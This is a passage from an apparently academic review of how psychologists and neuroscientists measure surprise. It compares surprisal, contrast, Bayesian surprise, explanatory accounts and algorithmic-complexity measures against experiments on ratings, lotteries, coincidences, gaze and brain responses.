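The paper leaves surprisal out of the comparison because its range differs from that of the ratings, which makes the average error meaningless. But a correlation doesn't depend on the range, so the paper could have reported one. The correlations for the other formulas may also be unusually high because the same person supplied both the probabilities and the surprise ratings. Someone who has just written "45%, 45%, 10%" can easily work out a consistent surprise rating without imagining any reaction.

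The formula also fits readers' ratings of Erik's wins poorly. When Erik is in second place, the leader's chance of winning is at most 62.6%, so Erik's win scores at most 0.32. When he comes from the pack and no other runner is a favourite, his win scores zero, but readers rated it 3.96 out of 5. Treating "somebody else wins" as a single alternative with a probability of 85.9% raises that score to 0.78, but this is higher than the score for the win from second place, which is again the wrong order. Neither grouping gives the two wins high and nearly equal scores, as readers did.

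### Rain on one day a week

Maguire and colleagues think surprise depends on how hard it is to fit an event into one's picture of the situation. They call this the integration hypothesis. If you can't explain why your house keys are missing, you may be very surprised, but the surprise should subside once you realise you must have left them in the door.

They tested the idea on 84 students, who read four descriptions of the weather and rated both the probability of rain the next day and how surprising it would be. Two descriptions made rain unlikely. One was "It rains one day a week", and the other was a forecast of high pressure and clear, sunny conditions over the next few days.

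| Description | Average probability of rain | Surprisal (bits) | Average surprise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It rains one day a week" | 15% | 2.74 | 2.6 |
| Forecast of clear, sunny weather | 16% | 2.64 | 5.2 |

The students' surprise rating doubled, while their probability rating hardly changed. The order in which they gave the two ratings made almost no difference. Maguire and colleagues explain that rain tomorrow is compatible with rain falling one day a week, so nobody has to change their picture of the weather, but rain is hard to reconcile with the forecast.

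If the outcomes are "rain" and "no rain", the contrast measure gives 0.77 for the first description and 0.75 for the second, so it doesn't predict this result. It predicts the result better if readers of the first description think of the week as a lottery among seven days. Then tomorrow is no less likely than any other day to be the wet one, and the contrast is zero. As with the lottery winners, the prediction depends on which alternatives people have in mind, and their probability ratings don't show which ones those are.

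Bayesian surprise explains the experiment more naturally. Somebody who accepts that it rains one day a week learns almost nothing from one wet day, while somebody who trusts a forecast has reason to start doubting it. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the forecast is sound, and gives rain a 7% chance if it is and 97% if it isn't. Her overall credence in rain is 16%, as in the experiment. If it rains, her credence that the forecast was unsound rises from 10% to 61%, which is a Bayesian surprise of 1.1 bits. Nobody asked the students how much they trusted forecasts, so this is only one way to explain their ratings.

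Maguire and Maguire excluded 23 of the 84 students for giving rain more than a 20% chance when it rains one day a week. These students' average answer was 61%, and the researchers concluded that they were confusing probability with surprise. That may be right, since one day in seven is only 14%. But if some of them did think rain was likely, their low surprise would have been what surprisal predicts, and the exclusion removed them from the comparison. The remaining students may have got 15% by dividing one by seven, without being nearly as doubtful about rain as that number would imply.

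### Adding a cause

Anna has a job interview and sets her alarm for 7 a.m., but it doesn't ring. Would you be less surprised if the power had also gone out during the night?

Maguire and colleagues put questions like this to 52 students, using 16 stories. The average surprise rating was 4.95 out of 7 for the unexpected outcome alone, 4.46 with a detail that helped to explain it, such as the power cut, and 5.04 with an irrelevant detail, such as a good night's sleep. The irrelevant detail served as a control, showing that people don't simply average a surprising event with an ordinary one.

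This result is the reverse of what surprisal predicts for anyone with coherent credences. "There was a power cut and the alarm failed" can't be more probable than "the alarm failed", so it can't have a lower surprisal. Maguire and colleagues say the extra detail lowers surprise even though it lowers probability.

That holds only for coherent probabilities, and the ones people gave were not coherent. In another experiment with the same stories, 100 students rated either surprise or probability. The helpful detail lowered average surprise from 5.07 to 4.21 and raised average probability from 15.2% to 24.2%. Probability went up in 15 of the 16 stories, which is the conjunction effect again. Surprisal calculated from these averages falls from 2.72 to 2.05 bits, in line with the surprise ratings. The experiment therefore counts against surprisal only if the probabilities have to be coherent.

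Probability ratings also predicted surprise better than contrast did. Across the stories, surprise had a correlation of −0.52 with the probability of the unexpected outcome and 0.30 with contrast, calculated as a simple difference between probabilities. The correlation with contrast was not statistically significant. Maguire and Maguire had found a similar pattern among 120 students, with correlations of −0.42 and 0.11. Contrast may still matter, because with only 32 pairs of ratings, a correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to 0.59. Every outcome in the comparison was also unexpected, so it left out the victories by favourites that had most supported the contrast measure in the election experiment.

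One of the stories, in which Sarah knocks on her parents' door, shows why contrast may be hard to calculate. If either parent is equally likely to answer, the most probable outcome has a probability of at most 0.5, which limits its contrast with any other outcome. But a stranger answering seems just as surprising as it would if only one parent lived there. A defender of contrast can say that Sarah expects "one of my parents", which is how most participants described the expected outcome. Maguire and colleagues reply that this concedes their point, because expectations are then general rather than about one definite outcome. It does concede that expectations are general, but one can still assign a probability to "one of my parents" and calculate a contrast with it.

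People may report a higher probability for the alarm's failure with a power cut *because* they can imagine being less surprised by it. Maguire and colleagues suggest that people often judge likelihood this way. If so, a close match between probability and surprise ratings would not show that surprise depends on probability.

### The work of explaining

Foster and Keane, in *Why Some Surprises are More Surprising than Others*, propose that people judge how surprising an event is by how much mental work it takes to explain it. A missing wallet brings several explanations to mind at once, such as theft or a hole in a pocket. A missing belt does not. (The only explanation they could think of was that the owner had left it at airport security.)

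In one of their eight experiments, 40 students read that Rebecca goes for a swim at the beach and, after drying herself, notices that her skin has turned red. In another version, it has turned turquoise. Across nine such pairs of stories, the more familiar outcomes got an average surprise rating of 3.92 and the stranger ones 5.73. People also agreed more about how to explain the familiar outcomes, which suggests they were drawing on shared, ready-made explanations.

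Red skin is also far more probable than turquoise skin. Foster and Keane sorted outcomes into the two kinds partly by asking people whether each one fell "within the range of reasonable outcomes", which is close to asking how probable it was. So we can't tell from these comparisons whether probability or ease of explanation is responsible for how surprised people said they were. Foster and Keane also tried several more useful tests, which kept the event the same and changed how hard it was to explain.

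Participants reported less surprise when they first wrote down an explanation than when they first answered two comprehension questions. The average ratings were 4.40 and 5.27 in the first experiment, and 5.09 and 5.56 in the second. Foster and Keane conclude that participants who wrote an explanation had already worked out part of it before they rated their surprise.

Maguire and colleagues had got a different result with 95 students. Those who wrote an explanation before rating the outcome gave an average surprise rating of 4.84, which wasn't significantly different from the 5.01 given by those who only rated it. A third group read the most popular of those explanations as part of the outcome, and their average was 3.97. Maguire and colleagues concluded that people need to know what the cause was to be less surprised, and that a possible cause isn't enough. The two sets of results may conflict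 less than they seem to, because the comparison groups did different things. Foster and Keane's comparison group answered comprehension questions, including one about the strange outcome itself, and answering it may have made them more surprised.

Another 40 students had to give either one explanation or three. For familiar outcomes, the average surprise rating was 3.17 after one explanation and 3.75 after three. For strange outcomes, the averages were nearly the same (5.72 and 5.76), perhaps because the ratings were already near the top of the scale. Surprisal and contrast give no reason to expect any difference. However, students who struggled to find a third explanation may have decided that the event was less likely than they had thought, and nobody in this experiment rated probabilities. Or thinking of three causes may have left them less sure which one was at work, in which case the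 integration hypothesis would also predict more surprise.

**Helpful and unhelpful hints.** In the third kind of test, Gary is on holiday in a French village and sees his next-door neighbour walk past the café. Readers saw one keyword before this outcome. "Copycat" helps explain it, since the neighbour may have copied Gary's choice of holiday, but "circus" doesn't. Other readers learned instead that a rhino charged through the café, which "circus" does help explain. For familiar outcomes, the average surprise rating was 3.20 after a helpful keyword and 4.47 after an unhelpful one. For strange outcomes, the ratings were 5.83 and 6.28.

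A separate group of 32 students rated the probability of the same outcomes. The type of keyword had no significant effect on their ratings, which Foster and Keane count as evidence against accounts based on probability. However, the average ratings did shift in the direction those accounts predict. Across the four sets of materials, familiar outcomes averaged about 40% with a helpful keyword and 34% with an unhelpful one, while strange outcomes averaged about 11% and 8%. These differences are small and could be due to chance. If they are real, they amount to only 0.2 to 0.4 bits of surprisal, which seems too little to explain a rise of 1.27 points in surprise.

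The hints are the best evidence that ease of explanation matters beyond probability. The theory's weakest part is that nobody has directly measured the mental work of explaining. Counting explanations is not a reliable substitute. In one experiment, readers who learned that a woman's handbag was open were less surprised that her wallet had gone. But readers given such details produced fewer other explanations, an average of 1.58 against 2.21 for readers without them. Response times don't help much either. People took about a second longer to rate the stranger stories in one experiment, but two later experiments found no reliable difference between strange and familiar outcomes.

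### Importance

Readers in Gendolla's study expected a student to be more surprised by failing an important exam than a less important one. If students work harder for exams they care about, they are less likely to fail them, so surprisal and contrast also predict more surprise.

On the explanatory account, failing an important exam is more surprising partly because students work harder for important exams. "She didn't study" readily explains failing an exam that doesn't matter, but it is much less convincing when the exam is important. Importance could therefore raise surprise solely by making the failure harder to explain.

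A raffle would be a cleaner test than an exam, because a larger prize doesn't make winning less probable or harder to explain. Higher surprise ratings for the larger prize would support Baras and Na'aman's view, provided people could separate their surprise from their joy.

### Changing Erik's story

Suppose Erik wins from second place. The next table shows what each account predicts if we change the story or the task. We assume that the reader has coherent credences that change only when the story changes them.

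| Change | Surprisal | Contrast | Integration | Difficulty of explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several rivals share the leader's chance of winning, and Erik's stays the same | No change | Less surprise | Less, if readers now think that anyone could win | Less, if his win is easier to explain |
| The outcome becomes "the leader stumbled and Erik won" | More surprise, or no change | More surprise, or no change | Less surprise | Less surprise |
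| The reader first thinks of a possible reason for his win | No change | No change | Little change, because the reason is only a guess | Less surprise |
| The prize becomes much larger | No change | No change | No change | No change |

If significance matters in its own right, surprise should rise in the last row, where none of these four accounts predicts a change. In the second row, the two probability-based measures make different predictions from the two psychological accounts, but only if the experimenter mentions the stumble as part of the *outcome*. If readers learn about the stumble earlier in the story, Erik's chance of winning goes up, and surprisal also predicts less surprise.

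In their handbag experiment, Foster and Keane put the helpful details before the outcome, and average surprise fell from 4.41 to 2.90. The fall is larger than in the alarm experiments, but it is weaker evidence against surprisal because losing a wallet is more probable if the bag is open. Foster and Keane acknowledge that most probability-based theories can explain this result.

### What do the ratings measure?

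Participants in these experiments read about events such as losing a wallet or seeing a rhino. Foster and Keane accept that these readers were unlikely to feel the shock that a real event would cause. They defend written stories as a reasonable and more ethical way to study surprise, but they know of no study that has directly compared surprise at events people experience with surprise at events they read about. Until someone makes that comparison, the ratings are better evidence of how surprised people think they would be than of how surprised they would feel.

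Stories also present information in an unusual order. In real life, Anna would wake up late, be surprised, and perhaps learn about the power cut afterwards, but readers get both facts in one sentence and give one rating. A low rating might mean that they expect Anna to feel little surprise, or that they expect her to feel a shock followed by relief at finding the cause.

It isn't always clear whose surprise a reader is rating. Foster and Keane changed the question in one experiment to see whether it mattered. In describing the method, they say that participants rated how surprised they themselves would be if they were the character, but in the general discussion they describe the question as how surprised the character would be. The results followed the same pattern as before, which suggests that the change made little difference for these stories. The two questions could get different answers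 when the reader knows something the character doesn't, such as that friends have planned a surprise party.

Some studies use real facts instead of imagined events. In *Human Perception of Surprise*, Chhibber, Goh and colleagues (2018) showed 106 people recruited online facts about topics such as dwarf planets. People were far less likely to be surprised by a fact they said they already knew. An algorithm that scored each fact by how much its subject differed from others in its category correlated at only 0.27 with people's average judgments. The correlation may be low partly because people start from different beliefs. For example, some participants found it obvious that a magazine had named Sandra Bullock the most beautiful woman of 2015, while another was surprised because of her age.

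*Belief-consistent information is most shared despite being the least surprising* (2024) reports two larger experiments, with about 225 and 300 participants. Information that contradicted people's beliefs surprised them more than information that agreed with those beliefs, but making the information more novel had no detectable effect on surprise. People rated the more novel items as slightly less surprising, with correlations of −0.24 and −0.18. This supports the idea that surprise depends on contradicting an expectation. It also suggests that novelty, which Teigen and Keren treated as a form of contrast, doesn't always increase surprise.

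*Overprecision increases subsequent surprise* (2020) also used real outcomes, including people's weights and draws of numbered bingo balls. The bingo draws surprised people less. The paper suggests this may be partly because every ball is equally likely. That explanation fits the contrast measure, but guessing a weight also differs from predicting a draw in other ways.

The same paper, unusually, asks some participants how surprised they thought they *ought* to be, but it also describes their answers as predictions of how surprised they would be. Someone who expects to be astonished by ten tails in a row, but thinks a sensible person wouldn't be, would answer those two questions differently. The story experiments mostly ask "How surprised would you be?", which sounds like a request for a prediction. But a reader who has never found a rhino in a café may have little to base a prediction on,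 and may instead judge how surprised they ought to be.

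## Why do patterns surprise people?

Maguire and colleagues describe the Irish National Lottery, in which each draw picked six numbers from 1 to 45. The draws 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8, 11, 20, 29, 31, 45 each had one chance in 8,145,060, a surprisal of 23.0 bits. Most people would be astonished by the first draw and find the second unremarkable.

In 2009, Bulgaria's national lottery drew the same six numbers twice in a row. A commission investigated, even though any other set was just as likely to come up the second time and lottery officials insisted that nobody could have manipulated the draw.

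Schlesinger would answer that orderly draws are an improbable kind of draw, but he left it to intuition which kinds count. Researchers have tried to avoid relying on that intuition by asking either how briefly a person can describe the outcome or what the outcome suggests about its cause.

### The shortest description

The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints it. A sequence of a million zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. No program that prints a typical sequence of a million coin tosses is much shorter than the sequence itself.

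Few sequences of coin tosses have short descriptions. There are about a million programs of fewer than 20 bits (2^20 − 1), and about a billion possible sequences of 30 tosses. Each program prints at most one sequence, so at most one sequence in about a thousand has a program that short. A fair coin therefore seldom produces a sequence with such a short description.

The length of a description depends on the language. Maguire and colleagues imagine an ancient language in which the word "chisen" means 100100010011010011011111111100. Kolmogorov pointed out that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits, enough to hold the simulator. Those extra bits hardly matter for a million tosses, but for 30 tosses or six lottery numbers they can easily take up more space than the sequence itself.

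### Randomness deficiency

Maguire and colleagues propose that people are surprised when they find a pattern where their model of the situation implies there should be only noise. Their measure is

randomness deficiency of x = log₂ 1/P(x) − C(x | P),

where P(x) is the probability that the observer's model gives to x. The first term is the surprisal of x, which is also the length of the code x would get in an ideal code based on that model. The second is the length of the shortest program that prints x on a computer that can look up the model's probabilities.

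The 30 tosses that "chisen" stands for and a sequence of 30 zeros each have a surprisal of 30 bits. The first has no apparent description shorter than the sequence itself, so its deficiency is about zero. The second can be described as "Print thirty zeros", which is counted as 18, so its deficiency is 30 − 18 = 12.

The 18 is only illustrative, because it counts the characters in an English phrase while the 30 counts bits. At 5 bits per character, the phrase would take 90 bits, three times as many as the zeros themselves. A language designed for coin tosses could do the job in a few bits. (The messy sequence has a pattern too, a run of nine 1s. But specifying where the run starts and how long it lasts takes about as many bits as it saves.)

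Subtracting the complexity from the surprisal is important because the complexity alone can miss differences in how random sequences look. *Modeling the Overalternating Bias with an Asymmetric Entropy Measure* discusses a simpler score by the psychologists Falk and Konold, which counts one point for each run and two for each alternating stretch. XXXOOXO and XXXXXXXXXXXOOXO both score 4, although the long run makes the second look much less random. Their surprisals are 7 and 15 bits, so if their descriptions were equally short, the second would have the larger deficiency.

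Randomness deficiency also gives sensible results for most of the earlier lottery puzzles. In a fair lottery of 1,000 tickets, the winning ticket has a surprisal of 9.97 bits and takes about as many bits to name, so its deficiency is near zero. The 0.001 outcome of the gamble has the same surprisal but takes only about 1 bit to name, so its deficiency is about 9 bits. When 1,000 rare outcomes share half the probability, each still takes about 10 bits to name, so the deficiency is at most about 1 bit, whereas Weaver's index was 500. The measure works less well when one ticket is very slightly less likely than the others. A short program can look up the least probable ticket and print it, so that ticket's deficiency is high even though its probability is almost the same as the others'.

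Maguire and colleagues think their measure captures people's first reaction to something like a dog-shaped cloud, before they try to explain it.

They also apply it to broken patterns. Someone who has seen 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 would be more surprised by 86 than by 8, though 86 looks more random. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of about 1/n² to the sequence 1 to n and about 2^−n to any other sequence of n numbers. With 100 numbers, the unbroken sequence has a surprisal of 13 bits and takes about 7 bits to describe. A sequence that breaks the pattern only at the last number has a surprisal of 100 bits but still has a short description, so its deficiency is large.

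The argument fails for their own eight-number example if we take these probabilities literally. The broken sequence has a surprisal of only 8 bits, and describing it takes at least 8 bits because the description has to include the 86. The probabilities are meant only as rough orders of magnitude, so the formula gives no definite prediction for such a short sequence. Ordinary surprisal already explains the reaction, because someone who expects 8 thinks 86 is improbable.

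### Simplicity theory

A car's odometer reads 66,666 km. According to Dessalles (2011), in *Coincidences and the Encounter Problem*, this grabs children's attention, but 67,426 km does not. His simplicity theory defines

unexpectedness = generation complexity − description complexity.

Generation complexity is the number of bits needed to produce a situation, given how the observer understands the world. Description complexity is the smallest number of bits the observer needs to pick the situation out. Unexpectedness is the first minus the second. Generating a five-digit reading requires choosing five digits, at log₂ 10 or 3.32 bits each. To describe 66,666, the observer specifies one digit and copies it. The copying takes the same number of bits in generation and description, so it cancels, and the unexpectedness is 4 × 3.32 = 13.3 bits. For 67,426, generation and description both require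 all five digits, so the unexpectedness is zero.

This assumes that the driver glances at the odometer at an arbitrary moment. If she saw 66,665 a minute ago, 66,666 is already determined, so the reading isn't unexpected at all. That seems right for surprise, though the children may still be excited to see the number.

The theory offers a way to decide how people group outcomes. The lottery took 28.1 bits to select the Robinsons as winners. A stranger needs about 33 bits to pick them out from everybody alive, so for him the unexpectedness is negative. Somebody with 50 friends in the lottery needs only 5.6 bits to specify which friend won, so the unexpectedness is 22.5 bits. That equals the surprisal of "one of my friends wins", without anybody having to decide in advance to treat friends as a group.

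Dessalles applies the same reasoning to chance meetings, such as two Parisian colleagues running into each other in a small village in Guatemala. The meeting is more unexpected if the place needs a longer description or the person a shorter one. So meeting a colleague in an obscure backyard across town could be more surprising than meeting her at a large foreign airport, even though the airport is farther away.

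Critics object that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. If a program could calculate it, we could write a short program that searched for the first sequence with a complexity above a million bits and printed it. But that sequence would then have a short program, so its complexity could not be above a million bits. Dessalles replies that his theory concerns descriptions available to a particular mind, which cannot run every program. In *Unexpectedness and Bayes' Rule*, Sileno and Dessalles add that complexity is computable on a machine with limited resources.

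This answers the mathematical objection but leaves open what the limited machine is like. In *Algorithmic Simplicity and Relevance*, Dessalles (2011) suggests one independent check, ranking people or places by their number of search engine hits. On his ranking of ten American presidents, Barack Obama takes 0 bits, John Kennedy 1 and Gerald Ford 3. In his paper on coincidences, Dessalles leaves testing its predictions on people to later work and warns that it is difficult to surprise the same person repeatedly.

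### Finding the real lottery ticket

Maguire and colleagues ran an experiment using a compression scheme that encodes the steps between a lottery ticket's numbers. Smaller steps get shorter codes. A step of 1 takes 2 bits, a step of 2 takes 3, and any step of 9 or more takes 8. The ticket 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 takes 12 bits, while the average over 624 actual draws was 30.9 bits.

The researchers bought two randomly generated lottery tickets, 2, 8, 11, 19, 23, 38 (31 bits) and 6, 13, 17, 20, 43, 44 (30 bits). They hid each among four other sequences and asked 130 students to rank the five by how likely each was to be the real ticket. The students ranked the real one first 64% of the time for the first ticket and 66% for the second, compared with 20% for random guessing.

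This shows that people can tell typical tickets from more orderly ones. It is weaker evidence about surprise, a word the researchers deliberately avoided. They also chose compressible decoys, in four bands from 15–18 to 27–29 bits, so the real ticket always had the longest code. Nobody saw a sequence like 7, 13, 20, 29, 36, 45, which has the longest possible code, 43 bits, but is so evenly spaced that it might look suspicious.

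An ideal code would number all 8,145,060 tickets, using 23.0 bits for each, so this code uses about 8 bits more than it needs to for a typical ticket. By the definition of randomness deficiency, the shortest description should never be longer than the ideal one, so the real ticket and the two least orderly decoys all have a deficiency of about zero. A student who relied on deficiency alone could rule out the other two decoys but would then have to guess among the remaining three tickets, and would be right about 33% of the time. The students did nearly twice as well, so they must have noticed something else.

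### Patterns as evidence

The 20% baseline is also too low for anyone reasoning with probabilities. The students knew that only one of the five sequences was a real ticket. If they suspected that someone had made up the other four, an orderly sequence was more likely to be made up.

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2001), in *Randomness and Coincidences*, build an account of coincidences on this kind of reasoning. They measure how big a coincidence an outcome is by

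log₂ [P(x | regular process) / P(x | random process)].

Suppose the random process is a fair coin, and the regular one is a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Eight heads in a row have a probability of 1/256 for the fair coin and 1/9 for the other. They are 28 times as probable if the process is regular, so the measure is 4.8 bits. The sequence HHTHTTTH has probabilities of 1/256 and 1/630, which gives −1.3 bits, slight evidence for the fair coin.

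The hypotheses being compared determine which kinds of outcome matter. Four heads in four tosses are 3.2 times as probable with a biased coin as with a fair one, while 15 heads in 23 tosses are only 0.7 times as probable. Improbability alone would make the 15 heads the bigger coincidence. Griffiths (2004), in *Causes, Coincidences, and Theories*, points out that they are slightly less probable with a fair coin than four heads in four, at 5.8% against 6.25%.

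On this account, a strong coincidence need not convince anybody, because the credibility of the regular process after the outcome depends on the ratio multiplied by the prior odds. Griffiths tested this with 101 students, who read about experiments of 100 trials each. In one version, people had tried to influence coin tosses with their minds, and in the other, researchers had given pregnant rats drugs meant to affect the sex of their young. Both versions used the same numbers of heads or males, but students responded to 63 males about as they did to 87 heads. By his formula, 70 out of 100 is about 430 times as probable if there is an effect as if there is none. From the students' answers, he estimated typical priors of 0.23 for the drugs and 0.0004 for psychic powers. With those priors, a result of 70 makes the drug effect 99% likely and the psychic effect 15% likely.

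The evidence ratio also deals with flukes better than Bayesian surprise does. Ten heads in a row are 1,024 times as probable with a double-headed coin as with a fair one, so the measure is 10 bits even for somebody certain that the coin is fair. In another experiment, Griffiths told 235 students that German bombs in the Second World War had been equally likely to fall anywhere in London, then asked how big a coincidence various patterns of dots on a map were. Although the students had no reason to believe in a hidden target, they rated tighter and larger clusters as bigger coincidences, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the evidence for a common target.

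It is sensible to be struck by a coincidence if it is evidence for an unknown cause. In *From mere coincidences to meaningful discoveries*, Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2007) give the example of the physician John Snow, who noticed in 1854 that cholera deaths in London clustered around one water pump. This cluster supported his correct theory that infected water spread the disease. Londoners who saw meaningful clusters in the wartime bombing, however, were wrong. R. D. Clarke later counted 537 hits across 144 square miles and found the pattern that chance would produce. Griffiths and Tenenbaum conclude that people judge the strength of the evidence well but go wrong by thinking new causes too likely before they see it.

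The evidence for that conclusion depends partly on the researchers' choices. For a study in which 93 students rated sets of birthdays, Griffiths listed 11,358 possible regularities, such as "all on the same day" or "all in the same month", and gave some more weight than others. His predictions had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the ratings. The correlation fell to 0.10 when he gave every regularity equal weight and removed the formula's advantage for more specific ones. The good fit shows that people's ratings are consistent with sound inference from certain assumptions, but it doesn't show that those assumptions are reasonable. The students rated coincidence rather than surprise, and the two may differ.

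The list of patterns left out at least one that people noticed. Larger sets of unrelated birthdays got slightly higher ratings, though the model predicted the opposite. Griffiths asked 73 other students to explain their ratings, and 23 said that the dates were spread suspiciously evenly through the year. He could add this pattern to the list, but only after seeing the answers.

### Telling the two accounts apart

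The two accounts can amount to the same thing. Suppose the regular process is a computer running a program written by tossing a coin for each bit. A particular program of C bits then has a probability of 2^−C, so a sequence whose shortest program is C bits long has a probability of roughly 2^−C. Putting this into the formula for coincidences gives

log₂ [2^−C / P(x)] = log₂ 1/P(x) − C,

which is randomness deficiency. Maguire and colleagues accept that their approach and the Bayesian one are equivalent "at the limit". Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *Probability, algorithmic complexity, and subjective randomness*, likewise use complexity in a statistical account of what looks random. Sileno and Dessalles reverse the relation and conjecture that Bayes' rule is a special case of unexpectedness.

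The two accounts differ in practice because nobody can use the true shortest description. A researcher has to choose a code or a list of regular processes, and can usually find one that fits results already collected. These choices are close in the lottery experiment, where the step code can also serve as a regular process that produces each ticket with a probability of 2 to the power of minus its code length. The ticket 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 is then about 2,000 times as probable from that process as from a fair draw, while the 31-bit ticket is about 250 times less probable. The evidence ratio ranks all five sequences, including the three that deficiency leaves tied. The students' success therefore fits the Bayesian account somewhat better, even though Maguire and colleagues designed the experiment to test deficiency.

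Other findings suggest that ease of description matters too. Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2003), in *From Algorithmic to Subjective Randomness*, found that the regularities people detect in a sequence of two symbols depend on how it is presented. The presentation shouldn't affect an ideal reasoner, because it doesn't change what the sequence implies about its source.

Another problem for both accounts is that each places outcomes on a single scale from random to regular. *Regular and random judgements are not two sides of the same coin* reports a study in which 40 students in Florence compared pairs of eight-character sequences. Some chose the sequence more likely to come from a regular process, and others the one more likely to come from a random process. The two kinds of judgment were not simply opposites. Judgments about the birthdays came much closer to being opposites, with ratings of randomness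 from 120 students having a correlation of −0.94 with the earlier ratings of coincidence.

A better test would change the description without changing the evidence. An experimenter could teach people a short name for a messy sequence of tosses, as with "chisen", and make clear that no coin or cheat favours it. If a fair coin then produced that sequence, simplicity theory would predict surprise because people could now describe it in a word, even though the evidence ratio would be the same as before.

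The reverse test would keep the descriptions fixed and change the likely causes. Half the participants could learn that a faulty lottery machine tends to produce consecutive numbers, and the other half that it tends to produce evenly spaced ones. If surprise depends on the evidence, the first group should find 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 more surprising, and the second group should find 7, 13, 20, 29, 36, 45 more surprising. If it depends on the length of the description, both groups should find the consecutive numbers more surprising.

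## Which measures predict attention, brain responses and reading times?

People's ratings of their own surprise depend partly on how they understand the question, so researchers also record responses that don't require asking one, such as where people look, how their brains and pupils react, and how long they take to read a word. They compute a measure of surprise for each event and check how well it predicts the response.

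### When can an experiment tell two measures apart?

An experiment can favour one measure over another only if the two rank some events differently. Surprisal and 1 − p always rank events the same way, because each rises with the other. Other pairs generally rank events differently but agree in particular experiments. For example, Modirshanechi and colleagues proved that surprisal and Bayes factor surprise rank outcomes the same way if a participant's original credences made every outcome equally probable.

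If n outcomes were equally probable at the start, the Bayes factor surprise of an outcome is 1/(np), where p is its current probability. Like surprisal, it rises as p falls. Suppose a participant in an "oddball" task sees many red squares and an occasional blue disc. She began by thinking the two equally likely and has learned that the disc appears 20% of the time. The disc has a surprisal of 2.32 bits and a Bayes factor surprise of 2.5, while the square has 0.32 bits and 0.625. Both measures therefore predict that her brain will respond more strongly to the disc.

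This problem affects 11 of the 13 kinds of task that Modirshanechi and colleagues list. These include oddball tasks, tasks in which people predict numbers whose average shifts without warning, and gambling tasks in which the better option changes. When starting probabilities are only nearly equal, the difference between the measures is still too small to detect in practice.

If someone's credences about a quantity follow a bell curve of fixed width, the squared distance between forecast and result ranks outcomes exactly as surprisal does. An experiment under these conditions therefore can't show that the brain works with probabilities rather than distances.

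Bayesian surprise differs from surprisal even when starting probabilities are equal, because it depends on a person's credences in all the hypotheses. But improbable events often also change people's minds, so researchers need to design experiments that separate the two measures.

### Where people look

Itti and Baldi recorded the eye movements of eight people watching street scenes, video games and television. The 50 clips lasted about 25 minutes in all, and four people watched each one. A program passed small patches of the picture through 72 simulated detectors for features such as colour and motion, and computed how much each new frame changed the detectors' probability estimates about the patch.

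Of the 10,192 gaze shifts, 72% went to places with above-average Bayesian surprise, as did 84% of the shifts on which all four viewers agreed. Itti and Baldi also scored six measures by how well each distinguished the places people looked at from places chosen at random. Bayesian surprise scored nearly 20% higher than the runner-up, which detected features that stood out from their surroundings, and 60% higher than the best measure based on still images. A light that keeps blinking continues to score highly on the runner-up, but its Bayesian surprise soon falls as the program learns to predict it.

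None of the five rival measures was surprisal computed from the same detectors' beliefs, so the study doesn't show that a change of belief attracts the eye more than improbability does. The beliefs were also those of the simulated detectors, not the viewers. For example, a viewer might stare if she spotted her brother in a crowd, but the program had no information about which faces mattered to her.

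Looking may not increase steadily with surprise. Wu, Blanchard and colleagues (2022), in *Macaques preferentially attend to intermediately surprising information*, found that monkeys paid more attention to moderately surprising events than to events that were either more or less surprising, and they describe a similar pattern in humans, including infants. If adults watching television behave this way, a measure that predicted gaze perfectly would score the most surprising events lower than moderately surprising ones, so it would be a poor measure of surprise.

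### The brain's electrical response

The P300 is a positive voltage that electrodes on the scalp pick up roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare event. Mars, Debener and colleagues (2008), in *Trial-by-trial fluctuations in the event-related electroencephalogram*, measured it while people responded to images whose probabilities changed in each of 12 blocks. They modelled an ideal observer who kept track of the probabilities, and used the observer's credences to predict the size of the P300 on each trial. Surprisal predicted it better than a measure based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

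However, the P300 has more than one part, and the parts may follow different measures. In *A Computational Analysis of the Bayesian Brain*, Kolossa, Kopp and Fingscheidt (2015) had people watch four balls being drawn from a hidden urn and then infer which of two types of urn it was. This is one of the two tasks on the list with unequal starting probabilities, and it also separates surprisal from Bayesian surprise.

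Suppose nine out of ten urns contain mostly red balls and the tenth contains mostly blue ones. In one condition, 90% of the balls in each urn are its main colour, and in another, 70% are.

| Ball | Surprisal (bits) | Bayesian surprise, posterior first (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First ball is blue, 90% condition | 2.47 | 0.74 |
| Next ball after that, either colour | 1 | 0.53 |
| First ball is blue, 70% condition | 1.56 | 0.07 |

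The blue ball in the 70% condition is less probable than the second ball in the 90% condition, but it changes the participant's beliefs much less. A brain response that follows surprisal should therefore be larger for the blue ball, and one that follows Bayesian surprise should be smaller.

Kolossa and colleagues matched Bayesian surprise to the part of the P300 that is strongest towards the front and centre of the scalp, at about 356 milliseconds. They matched surprisal to the part further back, at about 380 milliseconds, and postdictive surprise, the change in a person's predictions, to a slower wave at about 504 milliseconds. *Frontal cortex tracks surprise separately for different sensory modalities* also links Bayesian surprise to the front part in its own experiment, and cites earlier work linking surprisal to the back part.

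The measures fitted the brain recordings better when Kolossa and colleagues distorted the ideal observer's probabilities, making it less certain, and better still when each participant had a separate distortion. They estimated the distortions from people's guesses about the urns instead of from the recordings, so they were not simply adjusting the credences to fit the brain data. This is good evidence that a measure predicts responses better when it uses probabilities closer to people's actual credences.

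It is harder to explain why the response that matched Bayesian surprise peaked slightly before the one that matched surprisal, because a brain can't register how much its beliefs have changed until they start to change. Gijsen, Grundei and colleagues (2021), in *Neural surprise in somatosensory Bayesian learning*, found an order that is easier to explain in 40 people who felt sequences of stimuli on the skin. Confidence-corrected surprise, which an observer can compute before settling on new beliefs, matched the response from about 70 milliseconds. Bayesian surprise matched a weaker response between 140 and 180 milliseconds. This fits the proposal that confidence-corrected surprise controls how much a person learns from an event, but the order alone doesn't show that the first response caused the learning.

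### Improbable events with nothing to teach

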